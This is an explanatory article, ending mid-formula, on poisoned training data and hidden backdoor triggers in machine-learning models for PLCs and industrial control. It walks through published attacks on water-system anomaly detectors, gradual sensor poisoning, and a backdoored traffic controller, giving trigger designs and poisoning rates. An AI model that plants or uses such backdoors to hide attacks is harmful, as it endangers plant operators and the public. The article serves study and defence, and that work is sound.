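# Poisoned training data in PLC and embedded control models: hidden triggers and how to test for them

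## What a PLC is and how a trained model gets into one

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged industrial computer that controls a physical process. It reads sensors, runs a program, and sets actuators, which are devices such as pumps and valves that act on the process. Water treatment plants, gas pipelines and food factories depend on PLCs.

Some PLCs now run machine-learning models as part of their program. Other models monitor PLCs for signs of faults or attack, and language models have begun to write PLC programs. All of these models get their behaviour from training data, so a person can change the behaviour by tampering with the data, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be an input, a plant state or a sequence of events. Without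 it, the model works about as well as an unpoisoned one, which is the main reason backdoors are hard to find.

### The scan cycle and the layers of software

PLCs replaced panels of relays, which are electrically operated switches. Engineers could change how a panel behaved only by altering the panel itself. The first PLC, the Modicon 084, appeared in 1968, and in 1993 the IEC 61131-3 standard brought the various PLC programming languages together. *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 133 papers on PLC security, describes the loop that a PLC runs, called the scan cycle. The PLC repeatedly reads its sensor inputs, executes its program on those values, and updates the outputs to the actuators.

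Each pass should take the same time. *ICSML* (Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos, 2022) gives times of milliseconds for industrial robots and as much as a second for slow petrochemical processes. If a pass overruns, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode. A model inside the PLC must therefore finish within the cycle, alongside everything else the PLC does, or spread its arithmetic over several cycles. Doumanidis and colleagues spread the arithmetic of a small image-recognition network over several 90-millisecond cycles, and each answer took 1.17 seconds to arrive.

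The software in a PLC comes in layers produced by different people. The vendor supplies the built-in firmware, which sits beneath anything the plant loads and includes the runtime system. According to *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022), the runtime system supervises the loaded program, called the control logic, and holds the scan cycle to its time limit. The plant's engineers write the control logic on an ordinary computer (the engineering station), usually in an IEC 61131-3 language, then compile it and load it onto the PLC.

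A trained model adds another item, the model file. It holds the numbers that training produced, which the control logic or the runtime uses to compute the model's output. An engineer can read control logic line by line and ask what each line is for, but nobody can read a model file that way. The desalination detector described below is one of the smaller networks run on a PLC, yet it has more than 28,000 weights and biases, none of which means anything by itself.

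### Three meanings of "poisoned firmware training data"

Ordinary firmware is not trained. Programmers write it and a compiler turns it into machine code, so it has no training data for anyone to poison. An attacker can certainly tamper with firmware, but that is conventional sabotage of software. When people speak of poisoned training data in connection with PLC firmware, they must mean one of these:

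- a trained model that runs inside the controller and contributes to its decisions;
- a trained model that monitors the controller or the plant and raises alarms;
- a language model that writes the code the controller runs.

*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field slightly differently. It distinguishes AI modules embedded in the control logic from "AI-assisted operation", which includes both generative models that write control programs and models for diagnostics and maintenance. When considering poisoning, it is better to treat the code-writing and monitoring models separately, because they do harm in different ways. A poisoned model in the control loop can send a wrong command. A poisoned monitoring model doesn't control equipment, but it can fail to raise an alarm when someone else tampers with it. A poisoned code-writing model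 leaves a fault in a program that may run for years after the model is no longer in use.

These categories overlap somewhat. A monitoring model can run on the PLC itself, as the desalination detector does, and a code-generating model can also deploy and run its code. Liu and colleagues had an agent built on the language model DeepSeek V4 write a sorting application, deploy it to a small computer and start it, with no manual step after the initial prompt. Three coloured LEDs stood in for a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. They argue that this arrangement is safer than letting AI control equipment directly, since deterministic logic still governs the actuators. That argument is reasonable for ordinary model error but weak for poisoning, because deterministic code carries out a planted fault as reliably as the rest of its instructions. They list formal verification of the generated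 logic among the problems still to solve.

### Models in real controllers

The German automation company Beckhoff sells the most direct example of a model inside the controller. Its TwinCAT software turns an industrial PC into a PLC, and a Beckhoff module runs imported models within TwinCAT's hard real-time environment, where the PLC program can call them every cycle. According to Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3* announcement, smaller networks can run at a cycle time of 50 microseconds, with a system response in under 100 microseconds. Larger networks can run in a separate server process with a graphics processor, but they respond only in near real time.

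Most of the applications on Beckhoff's product page, *TwinCAT Machine Learning*, are inspection jobs. For example, a large Chinese producer of instant noodles uses a model on an embedded PC to detect packaging errors from sensor data, and the PC sends the result to the production line's main controller. If that model fails, the company ships some badly packaged products. But the page also lists adjusting the feed of a milling machine and forecasting wind to align a turbine, where a model's output affects how heavy equipment moves.

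Beckhoff's module needs Beckhoff's software, and many PLCs cannot run outside programs at all. To get around this, Doumanidis and colleagues wrote ICSML, which contains everything needed to run a neural network and is written in Structured Text, one of the IEC 61131-3 languages. In principle, any PLC that complies with the standard can use it to run a network as part of its control logic. Structured Text makes this awkward because it has no recursion and cannot allocate memory at run time. On the same test board, ICSML ran about 20 to 30 times slower than TensorFlow Lite, a standard tool for small devices.

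It was fast enough for their case study, though. They connected a real PLC to a simulated desalination plant, where it regulated the flow of steam and ran a network to detect attacks on the process. Every 100 milliseconds, the network received the last 20 seconds of brine temperature and fresh water output and classified the plant as normal or under attack. It classified about 93.68% of these windows correctly. In the trial they plot, it flagged an attack five seconds after the attack started. The plant's average output was 19.18 tons a minute with or without the detector running, so the extra computation did not disturb the control task. ICSML is open source, but this was a demonstration and not a deployment.

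A trained model controls a distillation column at a working chemical plant in Japan. In March 2023 Yokogawa (2023), a maker of control systems, announced that the chemical company ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its AI controller for the column after a field test of almost a year. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The test began with 35 days of continuous operation in January and February 2022. Conventional control had never been able to run this column, so operators had been setting two valves by hand. Yokogawa reports that the AI cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. Its later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the controller as an everyday part of the plant's operations.

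This column uses a distributed control system, which is related to a PLC but larger. The difference matters less because Yokogawa also sells the same algorithm for its e-RT3 controllers, which are much closer to PLCs and have control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds (Yokogawa, 2023).

In the customer story, operators kept phoning a manager during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they would never have thought of. The AI turned out to be right, and they came to trust it. Strange valve movements alone therefore no longer give those operators a reason to step in, so the plant has lost an informal check that might have caught a backdoor. ENEOS Materials has other safeguards. Its staff point to separate safety instrumentation, and they can switch the AI off and return to normal control. Joint government guidance of December 2025 on AI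 in industrial systems calls for failsafes of the same general kind.

### From plant data to the device, and who could tamper on the way

Models get into the PLC in much the same way with Beckhoff and ICSML. Engineers collect data from the plant, train a model on an ordinary computer, convert it into a form the PLC can use, and load it. Different people handle the model, or what goes into it, at each step.

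Training data is usually collected at the plant. Doumanidis and colleagues recommend recording it on the PLC itself, because the PLC's input circuits round sensor signals in a particular way and the model should be trained on the kind of values it will receive in use. Insiders are best placed to tamper with the data at this stage, especially employees or contractors who can alter stored logs and whoever labels the data. An intruder who can falsify sensor readings during recording can also tamper with it.

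Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, report that their attack on fault-detection models succeeded even with 10% of the data poisoned. It is unclear whether that share carries over to other plants, but it gives a sense of scale. The desalination dataset covers 22 hours and 45 minutes, so poisoning a tenth of it would mean tampering with more than two hours of recordings, which a careful reviewer might notice. For an egg-sorting model that Beckhoff describes, trained on 200 photographs, a tenth would be 20 photographs.

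A reinforcement-learning controller may start training without a plant log. Yokogawa's algorithm was first trained on a simulator of the plant, and engineers then refined the result using the customer's data and know-how. In this kind of training, the simulator and the reward take over much of the dataset's role, so whoever builds them has corresponding influence over the controller.

Training often takes place outside the plant because it can need more computing power or expertise than the plant has. Companies hand it to a cloud service or a specialist, or start from a model that somebody else has already trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor poisoning of neural networks, showed that an outside trainer can return a network that performs very well on the customer's own test data but misbehaves on inputs the trainer has chosen.

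They also retrained a backdoored detector of US street signs for a new task, as a customer might, and found that the backdoor could survive. The trigger then cut accuracy by 25% on average. So a plant that fine-tunes a supplier's pre-trained model on its own clean data may not remove a backdoor. The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), also covers attackers who control the source code of the training software, including the open-source libraries it relies on, without touching the data.

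Conversion gets less attention. For Beckhoff's TwinCAT, engineers export the trained model to ONNX, a standard exchange format, and convert that file to XML or BML. With ICSML, they extract the weights into binary files and rebuild the network's structure in Structured Text. Conversion may also include quantization, which stores the numbers in fewer bits to save memory. The converted file is not the one the data scientists tested, and anyone who runs the conversion or supplies the tool for it can alter the model or substitute a different one.

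A model can still be replaced after it is loaded. Beckhoff advertises that customers can do this over the standard IT network while the machine is running, without recompiling. This is useful because plant conditions change and models need updating, but it also means that the model in the machine a year later may not be the one engineers approved at commissioning, and that anyone with access to the update route can change it. Retraining a model for an update can also bring in poisoned data. NIST notes that operators often retrain attack detectors for industrial systems on fresh operating data to keep up with gradual drift in the plant's signals, and that this gives an attacker who can imitate those signals another chance to teach the detector something false.

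### What makes it a backdoor

Gu and colleagues set out the two conditions that have defined a backdoor ever since. The model must keep its clean performance, meaning that it works about as well as an unpoisoned model when no trigger is present. It must also have a high attack success rate, meaning that it does what the attacker intended on most triggered inputs.

In symbols, let $f$ be the model that honest training would have produced and $g$ the tampered one. Write $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the right answer and $a$ for the answer the attacker wants. Then a backdoor requires

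$$\Pr[g(x)=y] \approx \Pr[f(x)=y] \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[g(T(x))=a] \approx 1,$$

where the second probability covers inputs whose right answer is something other than $a$. Take an invented example. An honest detector catches 95 of 100 simulated attacks, and so does the tampered one. With the trigger present, the tampered detector catches 3. Its clean performance has not moved at all and its attack success rate is 97%. An engineer who runs only the ordinary 100 attacks sees two identical detectors.

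The formula suits a model that picks from a list of answers. A controller outputs a continuous value, such as a valve position, so someone has to decide how close to the attacker's intended value counts as success. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that a triggered controller changes the command itself, and therefore what the machine physically does, instead of giving a wrong label as a triggered classifier would.

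Not all poisoning creates a backdoor. NIST calls attacks that make a model worse at everything "availability poisoning", and notes that standard performance measures usually reveal them because the scores drop. Such a model fails the clean-performance condition, and competent plant staff would reject it. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses a few specific cases for the model to get wrong, without using a trigger.

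In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input at run time to exploit the natural mistakes of a model whose training nobody has tampered with. The effect can look the same as a backdoor's, but the two differ for the defender in how long the threat lasts. Evasion requires the attacker to keep manipulating inputs, so it ends when the attacker loses access to them. A backdoor is copied with the model file to every controller that receives it, and it stays there until someone replaces or repairs the model.

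NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at run time, because the trigger has to appear in an input. In a photograph, the attacker has to add a sticker or a patch. In a plant, the attacker may need less control over the inputs, because a trigger can consist of actuator states, which change all day in normal operation. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* cites an attack on industrial anomaly detectors that used this kind of trigger.

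### What attackers were doing in 2026

No publicly known incident appears to have involved a poisoned model running in a working PLC. The published cases are researchers' demonstrations. This is only moderately reassuring, because a model with a backdoor looks sound until its trigger appears, and even then investigators might well blame the damage on a faulty sensor or a badly trained network. Still, attackers have had easier options, and the attacks on PLCs that US agencies described in 2026 were much simpler.

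On 19 August, five of those agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It describes attackers who search for Internet-reachable Siemens PLCs and use AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to access them through known vulnerabilities and default or weak credentials. The scripts can read and write the controller's memory and program. The agencies judge that the activity is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They also say that AI has greatly reduced the skill and time such tools require. The targeted PLC models include safety controllers, which a plant relies on when its main controller goes wrong.

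The advisory does not identify the attackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) mentions the advisory alongside earlier US warnings about Iranian hackers and early August reports of attacks on water systems in several states.

None of this involves training data. An attacker who can write to an exposed PLC does not need to corrupt a dataset months in advance. Poisoning would make more sense against a plant that has blocked such access, because the plant's own engineers load the poisoned model on an authorised workstation during a scheduled change. Most of the agencies' recommendations (take PLCs off the Internet, patch them, strengthen access controls, watch for write commands at odd hours) would not stop it.

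They would, however, help at the last step of the path, where someone swaps or edits a model file after testing. The agencies tell owners to verify their firmware versions against a trusted backup, the "gold copy". A plant could check its model files against a gold copy in the same way and catch a later swap or edit. If the poisoning happened during data collection or training, the gold copy contains the backdoor too, and the comparison will not reveal it.

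## Alarm models taught to ignore attacks on a water system

An anomaly detector compares a plant's sensor readings and actuator states with what it learned from normal operation, and raises an alarm when they differ. A backdoor in the detector is useful to someone attacking the plant by other means, for example by falsifying a tank's level reading so that the PLC overfills the tank. Researchers have poisoned these detectors mainly using data from two water systems, and the results are more mixed than they appear from the headline figures.

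### How an autoencoder raises an alarm

Many of these detectors are autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce their own input. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes a small one that takes the last 20 readings of four signals (80 numbers), passes them through a layer of 53, and then rebuilds all 80. The narrow layer can't hold a plain copy of the input, so the network has to rely on regularities in the plant, such as flow rising when a pump starts or a tank filling when more water enters than leaves.

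Engineers train the autoencoder on recordings of normal operation only. Afterwards it rebuilds normal data accurately and does badly on data that breaks the regularities. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error, and an error above a set threshold means an alarm. Because a single odd reading would cause too many false alarms, many detectors wait until the error has stayed above the threshold for a whole window, such as ten readings in a row. Kravchik and colleagues' rule is to raise an alarm if

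$$\min_{k \in W} \; \max_{i} \; |\hat{x}_{k,i} - x_{k,i}| > \tau,$$

where $x_{k,i}$ is the value of signal $i$ at time $k$, $\hat{x}_{k,i}$ is the rebuilt value, $W$ is the window and $\tau$ is the threshold. In words, at every moment in the window at least one signal must be off by more than $\tau$.

In an invented example, every signal runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the alarm threshold is an error of 0.2. An attacker reports a nearly empty tank, at −0.4, while the pump and flow signals fit a level of about 0.3. The network rebuilds a level close to 0.3, so the error is about 0.7 and the alarm sounds. Poisoning can silence the alarm either by training the network to rebuild the false value or by raising the threshold.

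Training on normal data alone is convenient because plants have few recordings of real attacks. But the training data then has no labels, so everything in it counts as normal, including any rows an attacker adds.

### An impossible combination of pumps and valves

Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, planted a backdoor this way. They used BATADAL, a public dataset from a simulated water distribution network with seven storage tanks, 11 pumps and five valves, modelled on a real medium-sized network. Each row holds 43 readings, and the training set has 48,107 rows of normal operation. The two test sets contain 14 attacks in total, many of which make a tank overflow or run dry.

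Walita and colleagues used a combination of on/off states across 12 actuators as the trigger. Of the 4,096 possible combinations, only 88 (about 2%) appear in the training data, which covers normal operation. They wrote one unseen combination into 2, 5, 10 or 20% of the training rows and left the sensor readings in those rows unchanged, so the detector trained on data that paired the combination with ordinary readings. At run time, the attacker disrupts the process while reporting this combination to the detector in place of the true actuator states, without having to switch any pumps to match it.

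The backdoor took about two minutes to prepare and needs no computation during the attack. Someone who wants to evade an untampered detector has to compute convincing false readings while the attack is under way, and one earlier method needed 2.28 seconds for each row. The backdoor also does not require the attacker to know in advance what the attack will look like in the data. Like other backdoors, it requires access to both the training and the inputs, which here means the data stream that feeds the detector. Walita and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be an insider or an outside company that trains the model, and they note that detectors of this kind are already sold commercially.

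They tried several versions of the poisoning. The table gives recall, the share of attack rows that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Mean recall over the 14 attacks, trigger present | Recall on the ordinary test data, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 0.58 (no trigger) | 0.597 |
| Trigger in extra, copied rows | 0.45 | 0.460 |
| Trigger written into existing rows | 0.48 | 0.467 |
| Existing rows, trigger found by automated search | 0.19 | 0.465 |
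| Existing rows, actuators of one PLC only | 0.52 | 0.480 |

The version with the searched trigger hid attacks far better than the others, cutting mean recall from 0.58 to 0.19. Its effect varied a lot between attacks. In four attacks where the untampered detector flagged 93% or more of the rows, the poisoned one flagged 5 to 13%. In two others, recall fell only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.84 in one and 0.83 in the other. The abstract's "perfect" concealment refers to two attacks in which recall fell to zero, but the untampered detector had flagged only about a third of the rows in those attacks.

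Recall here counts rows, so a recall of 0.07 means that the detector raises no alarm for 93% of the time steps of one attack, not that it misses 93% of attacks. It would still raise some alarms during most of the 14 attacks, but an operator who has learned to disregard brief alarms might not respond to any of them.

The other three versions look much weaker when the two columns are compared. A detector that flags 46% of attack rows without the trigger and 45% with it has become worse overall, but the trigger barely affects it. For the one-PLC version, recall was slightly higher with the trigger than without. Small differences between the columns mean little, because the left column averages over attacks and uses the best runs, while the right one pools all the rows. Only the searched trigger clearly produced a backdoor as defined in the previous section.

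Part of the fall to 0.19 could be plain evasion, which would have worked on the untampered detector too. Walita and colleagues found their best trigger with methods borrowed from evasion attacks, which look for inputs that a model already rebuilds well. They tested the untampered detector only on attacks without the trigger. Running it on the triggered attacks would show how much the poisoning added.

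The figure of 0.19 is also a best case for the attacker. On a separate test set of only attack rows, the most effectively poisoned detector with a searched trigger had a recall of 0.303, against 0.999 for the untampered one. When Walita and colleagues repeated the training with ten different random seeds, which determine, among other things, which rows get the trigger, recall ranged from about 0.44 to 0.55. An attacker who poisons a plant's data gets one training run, usually can't choose the seed, and should expect a recall closer to the average of 0.522.

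That average probably also explains why two different figures are reported for the drop in recall. The published abstract gives 0.477, the difference between 0.999 and 0.522 on the separate test set. The table of the 14 attacks and the abstract in the repository of Walita and colleagues' institute both give 0.39. The 0.39 figure is better to quote because it covers all 14 attacks, including those the detector was never good at catching.

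#### An attacker with one PLC

To use the trigger found by search, an attacker must be able to falsify all 12 actuator states. In a real network, several PLCs report these states, and an intruder may control just one, which leaves far fewer possible triggers. One PLC handles three actuators, and only one of their eight possible combinations never occurs in normal operation. Two others handle four actuators each, with 10 and 12 unseen combinations out of 16.

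With this restriction, mean recall fell only from 0.58 to 0.52, and recall for five of the 14 attacks stayed the same or rose slightly. A pattern in three or four of the 43 readings is apparently too small a part of the input to change how the network rebuilds the rest. If the data from each PLC reaches the detector by a separate, protected route, an attacker therefore has to break into several of them to get the stronger result.

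#### What the plant could have noticed

On data without the trigger, poisoning with the searched trigger lowered the detector's accuracy, the share of all rows it classifies correctly, only from 0.936 to 0.919. Recall, the share of attack rows it detects, fell from 0.597 to 0.465, so the poisoned detector missed roughly 475 more attack rows out of about 3,600. Accuracy fell less because only about 13% of the test rows belong to attacks. Walita and colleagues conclude that the poisoning does not dramatically affect the detector's ordinary performance, but that depends on the measure.

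A plant could therefore notice the change if it had an untampered detector for comparison. A plant that buys its detector ready-made has no such baseline. It would see a recall of 0.465 and might conclude that the product is mediocre.

It isn't clear why recall fell without the trigger, but one possible cause is a higher alarm threshold. If engineers set the threshold from errors on the training data, and the model reconstructs the poisoned rows less accurately, the threshold rises and the detector becomes less sensitive to all anomalies. In one of the single-PLC experiments, the detector trained with 2% poisoned rows had a threshold more than twice as high as those of the other detectors. Walita and colleagues report the higher threshold but do not investigate it.

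The trigger is easy to spot in the training data. At 5% poisoning, about 2,400 rows contain a combination of pump and valve states that the water network never uses. Tallying the combinations would reveal it, and an engineer who knows the plant could recognize that it makes no sense (a later section covers methods for screening training data). The plant can't do this if the supplier poisons the data in-house and delivers only the finished model. But it can still compare each reported state with its own list of the 88 combinations it has actually used. This check involves no trained model, so nobody can poison it through training. It would raise some false alarms, for example during maintenance, when operators run pumps in unusual ways.

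### A trigger made of plausible readings

An attacker could avoid that check by choosing a trigger that looks like ordinary process data. *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and Euom, December 2025) tested this on SWaT, a scaled-down, working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Six PLCs run its six stages. The public dataset records 51 sensors and actuators every second over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks.

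The trigger uses two flow meters whose readings normally rise and fall together. Kim and colleagues altered the data so that one fell as the other rose, and adjusted a tank level to match the altered flows. The trigger adds only a small wave to the signals, designed to stay close to normal values, so a simple range check would probably miss it. They call this a semantic backdoor because the trigger lies in what the readings mean together rather than in any single reading.

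Kim and colleagues used clean-label poisoning, which alters inputs but leaves their labels unchanged. They chose it because a reviewer who finds rows with obviously wrong labels will suspect tampering.

The detector combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model instead of using an autoencoder. The hidden Markov model treats the plant as moving between five hidden operating modes and estimates the current mode from the readings. With the trigger present, the poisoned detector classified 68.5% of samples as normal, as the attacker wanted. Without the trigger, poisoning reduced accuracy from 0.969 to 0.882 and recall from 0.950 to 0.866.

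The share of wrong answers nearly quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.8%, which doesn't really fit Kim and colleagues' description of the poisoned detector as performing normally. Any plant that compared the new detector with the old one would see the difference. The poisoned detector also still flags almost a third of triggered samples. At one sample per second, it would probably alert somebody within seconds, unless its alarm rule requires a long unbroken run of flagged samples.

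To poison the data, Kim and colleagues altered about 100,000 of 449,919 samples (22%), then retrained the detector on four fifths of the altered samples. At one sample per second, 100,000 samples cover nearly 28 hours of plant operation.

They also describe the data inconsistently. In one place they write that they used only data from normal operation, and in another that the 449,919 samples came from attack scenarios. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on PLCs, gives 449,919 as the number of samples in SWaT's attack-period record, with about 12% of them under attack. The normal record has 495,000 samples. The data therefore seem more likely to have come from the attack period, but then it is hard to tell which samples counted as attacks and what a recall of 0.866 measures.

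In the BATADAL experiments, Walita and colleagues paired the trigger with a separate attack, such as a falsified tank level, and tested whether the detector missed that attack. Kim and colleagues' 68.5% success rate is the share of triggered samples that the detector classified as normal. It shows that the detector often treated the reversed relation between the meters as normal, but not that the trigger would hide an overflowing tank. Kim and colleagues also don't report how the original detector classified the triggered samples, so it is unclear how much of the 68.5% is due to the poisoning.

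The two flow meter readings are harder to spot than the impossible pump combination. Each value is reasonable, so an operator glancing at a screen would hardly notice them. An engineer who plotted one meter against the other would notice at once, but 51 signals form 1,275 pairs, and the defender doesn't know beforehand which pair to plot.

#### Triggers fitted to each input

Jean and Kuniyilh, whose experiments with 10% poisoning the previous section mentioned, used no fixed trigger. They trained a second neural network to make the smallest change to each input that would produce the wrong answer. They worked with a simulation of the IEEE 123-bus system, a standard test circuit for electricity distribution, and two kinds of fault, voltage too high and voltage too low. The detector matches a snapshot of the grid to the written description that fits it best, and one of the descriptions is that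 there is no fault.

The poisoned samples came from the "no fault" class and kept their true label, so this is clean-label poisoning as well. The trained detector tended to miss real faults when the data contained the trigger. On clean data, its accuracy was 0.84 and its recall was 0.84, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for the untampered model. These are averages over 10, 20 and 30% poisoning, so they do not show the loss at 10% alone. For triggered data, Jean and Kuniyilh graph F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, but give no numerical attack success rate. The scores for the fault classes fall further as the share of poisoned data grows.

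The four-point loss of recall is the smallest in the three studies, although Walita and colleagues' detector lost less accuracy because attacks were so rare in its test data. But Jean and Kuniyilh assume a powerful attacker, who takes part in the training, receives feedback on the model's errors, and during the attack runs the second network on live data from compromised points in the grid. Such an attacker is more like a dishonest supplier who later breaks into the grid's network than an employee with access to the logs. The whole experiment is simulated, so it doesn't show whether the altered readings would pass as real in an actual grid.

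### Gradual poisoning through the plant's own sensors

All these attackers can alter training data directly. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, earlier considered a much weaker attacker, who controls a sensor in the plant but has no access to the training files. Operators retrain the detector to keep up with drift in the plant's signals. The attacker exploits this by reporting slightly false readings, which enter the next training set and shift what the detector treats as normal a little at a time. Signal drift can be very large. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) excluded SWaT's chemical analysers from its detector training because their baselines had shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings.

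The attacker faces two constraints. Kravchik and Shabtai assume that operators retrain only on data that raised no alarm, so every false reading has to stay below the threshold. The PLC also receives the same false readings as the detector, so this attacker, unlike Walita and colleagues', cannot send different readings to the two.

The researchers gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector and tried to hide ten of the SWaT attacks. They succeeded with four, and only after scaling the attacks down. For three of those four, adding two related sensors to the model blocked the poisoning completely. The fourth, once scaled down, was too small to raise an alarm even without poisoning. When the researchers halved the alarm threshold so that the detector would catch it, the poisoning failed to hide it.

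Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of physical processes are harder to poison than image classifiers, and gave plausible reasons. The signals in a plant constrain one another, so a false tank level has to be consistent with the flows and pumps around it. Most of the SWaT attacks also used readings far outside the normal range, such as a level sensor reading of 1.81 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1.0. The researchers added that a small network has few parameters, so it may be impossible to change them enough for such a reading to pass as normal without worsening the results on normal data.

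#### The later attacks that worked

A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported the opposite in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They took seven of the same ten attacks, all of which falsify a tank level, and hid every one from a detector that used sequences of only two readings. With the simpler of their two algorithms, hiding each attack took 1 to 11 poison samples. A sample is a falsified stretch of signal long enough to cover the signal's natural cycle.

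The number of sensors does not explain the reversal. Two of the attacks that the researchers could not hide from a four-signal model in 2020 succeeded in 2021 against a model of the same four signals, after other parts of the experiment had changed.

First, the attacks were imitations of those recorded in SWaT. SWaT's records contain the false sensor values reported during each attack, but not the true ones. Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct the true values, found the results too imprecise, and instead made the same kinds of change to stretches of normal data. These changes moved a reading by no more than the width of its normal range, whereas many of the original attacks were far larger. The data around each false reading came from normal operation.

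They had also changed the training. In 2020 they added the poison to a fixed set of normal data, which kept counteracting the poison's effect on the model. In 2021 they retrained the already trained model each time on the new poison and only the latest part of the normal data. They report that another way of mixing old and new data required more poison but led to the same overall findings.

Neither paper tests these changes one at a time. The size of the attacks probably matters most, because larger shifts generally needed more poison in both papers. If so, the two results are compatible, and an attacker with one sensor can gradually train a detector to accept a moderately wrong tank level but not a wildly implausible one. A moderate error may be all the attacker needs, since a PLC will keep filling a full tank if the sensor reading says it is half empty.

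In many of the tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. In a plant, that would mean falsifying a sensor's readings for a long time, during which an operator might notice or ordinary drift might undo the poisoning.

#### When the plant reacts to the poison

Because recorded data cannot show how a running plant reacts to false readings, Kravchik and colleagues repeated the work in 2022 on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark in control engineering. Their attacks aimed to force a shutdown by falsifying one sensor's readings. The plant's controllers compensated for each false reading, which disturbed other signals and made the poison likely to set off the alarm. Badly timed poison could also shut the plant down early and expose the attempt.

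Kravchik and colleagues got round this by training two further models, which predicted how the plant would respond and whether it would shut down. Using these models, they hid all four attacks after four to 11 poison samples. Three of the attacks had each triggered between 73 and 276 alerts before the poisoning, and triggered none afterwards. The fourth still triggered 71 of its original 349 alerts, but these came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be of use. This is the strongest evidence in the series, because the false readings affected how the simulated plant behaved. However, the method requires a lot of knowledge about the plant. The researchers could run the simulator repeatedly to train their prediction models, whereas few attackers have a faithful copy of the plant they are attacking.

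The poisoning also depended on knowing the detector's design. Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoned data made for an autoencoder on a convolutional network, which has a different internal structure. The poisoning failed in all 70 configurations, although it reduced the convolutional network's error on the attack it was meant to hide. When only the training algorithm differed, between 28 and 40% of the successful poisonings still worked.

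Some detector settings made poisoning harder with little loss of normal performance. Lowering the threshold on SWaT from 0.2 to 0.05 caused no false alarms, and at lower thresholds many poisonings failed or needed far more samples. Longer input sequences also made poisoning harder, and reduced the overall detection score by only 2 to 4%. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths side by side, where either can raise the alarm, made it harder still. On artificial signals, the attacker needed five samples for one detector and three for the other, but 12 for the pair. For a somewhat larger attack, the numbers were eight, five and 62.

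These settings work against an attacker who has to get each false reading past the detector. They would help less against the poisoning of the BATADAL detector, because someone who edits the training file before the first training run has no detector to get past. Restricting who can write to the training data matters more than the threshold in that case.

#### One planned attack or any attack

Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning has no trigger. It hides one attack that the attacker has planned in detail, so it is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. Walita and colleagues' method does not require the attacker to predict the attack, which they present as its main advantage. Using Kravchik and colleagues' models and data, they tested whether poison meant to hide one attack also hides others. For each of seven SWaT attacks, they poisoned a detector to hide that attack and then tried the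 other six. Over all 42 pairings, the poison hid the other attack completely in 26 and not at all in 16.

They read this as a lack of strong guarantees, which is fair, but 26 out of 42 is more than half. This is more worrying for defenders than the original papers' findings, because poison meant for one attack may also help several others go undetected. All seven attacks falsify a tank level, though, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on pumps or chemical dosing. Walita and colleagues also could not reproduce comparable poisoning results on BATADAL, while the 2022 paper reports success with two BATADAL attacks on a model of just four signals.

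Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of one or two detector designs. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) compared 11 detectors on SWaT, using three families of attack on the training data and four levels of contamination. Strong performance on clean data did not imply robustness to poisoning, so a plant that picks its detector by benchmark score may end up with one that is easy to poison.

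## Neural controllers that send wrong commands in chosen states

A neural controller with a backdoor can cause damage directly, unlike a poisoned anomaly detector, because its output is the command. The main demonstrations use cars and robots, not PLCs, and most were done in simulation.

### A car that speeds up when it should brake

Traffic on a busy road can form stop-and-go waves without an accident, because drivers react late to the car in front and then brake too hard. One well-controlled car can smooth out these waves. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) added a backdoor to a controller that had learned to do this by reinforcement learning.

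The simulated road was a ring 230 metres long with 21 vehicles, one of them driven by the controller. At each step the controller received the speed and position of its own car and of the car ahead, and output an acceleration. Before any tampering, the controller removed the traffic waves in about 50 seconds.

To plant the backdoor, the researchers collected 80,000 pairs of readings and actions from the untampered controller. They added 800 pairs that matched particular readings with a harmful acceleration, then retrained the controller on the mixture. Each poisoned pair combines a reading that could occur in real traffic with an acceleration a car might make, but the acceleration is wrong for that reading.

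Wang and colleagues use tolerances to decide when a continuous command counts as the one the attacker wanted. As before, let $f$ be the honest controller and $g$ the tampered one. Write $R$ for the set of trigger states and $a(x)$ for the command the attacker wants in state $x$. Then $g$ has a backdoor if

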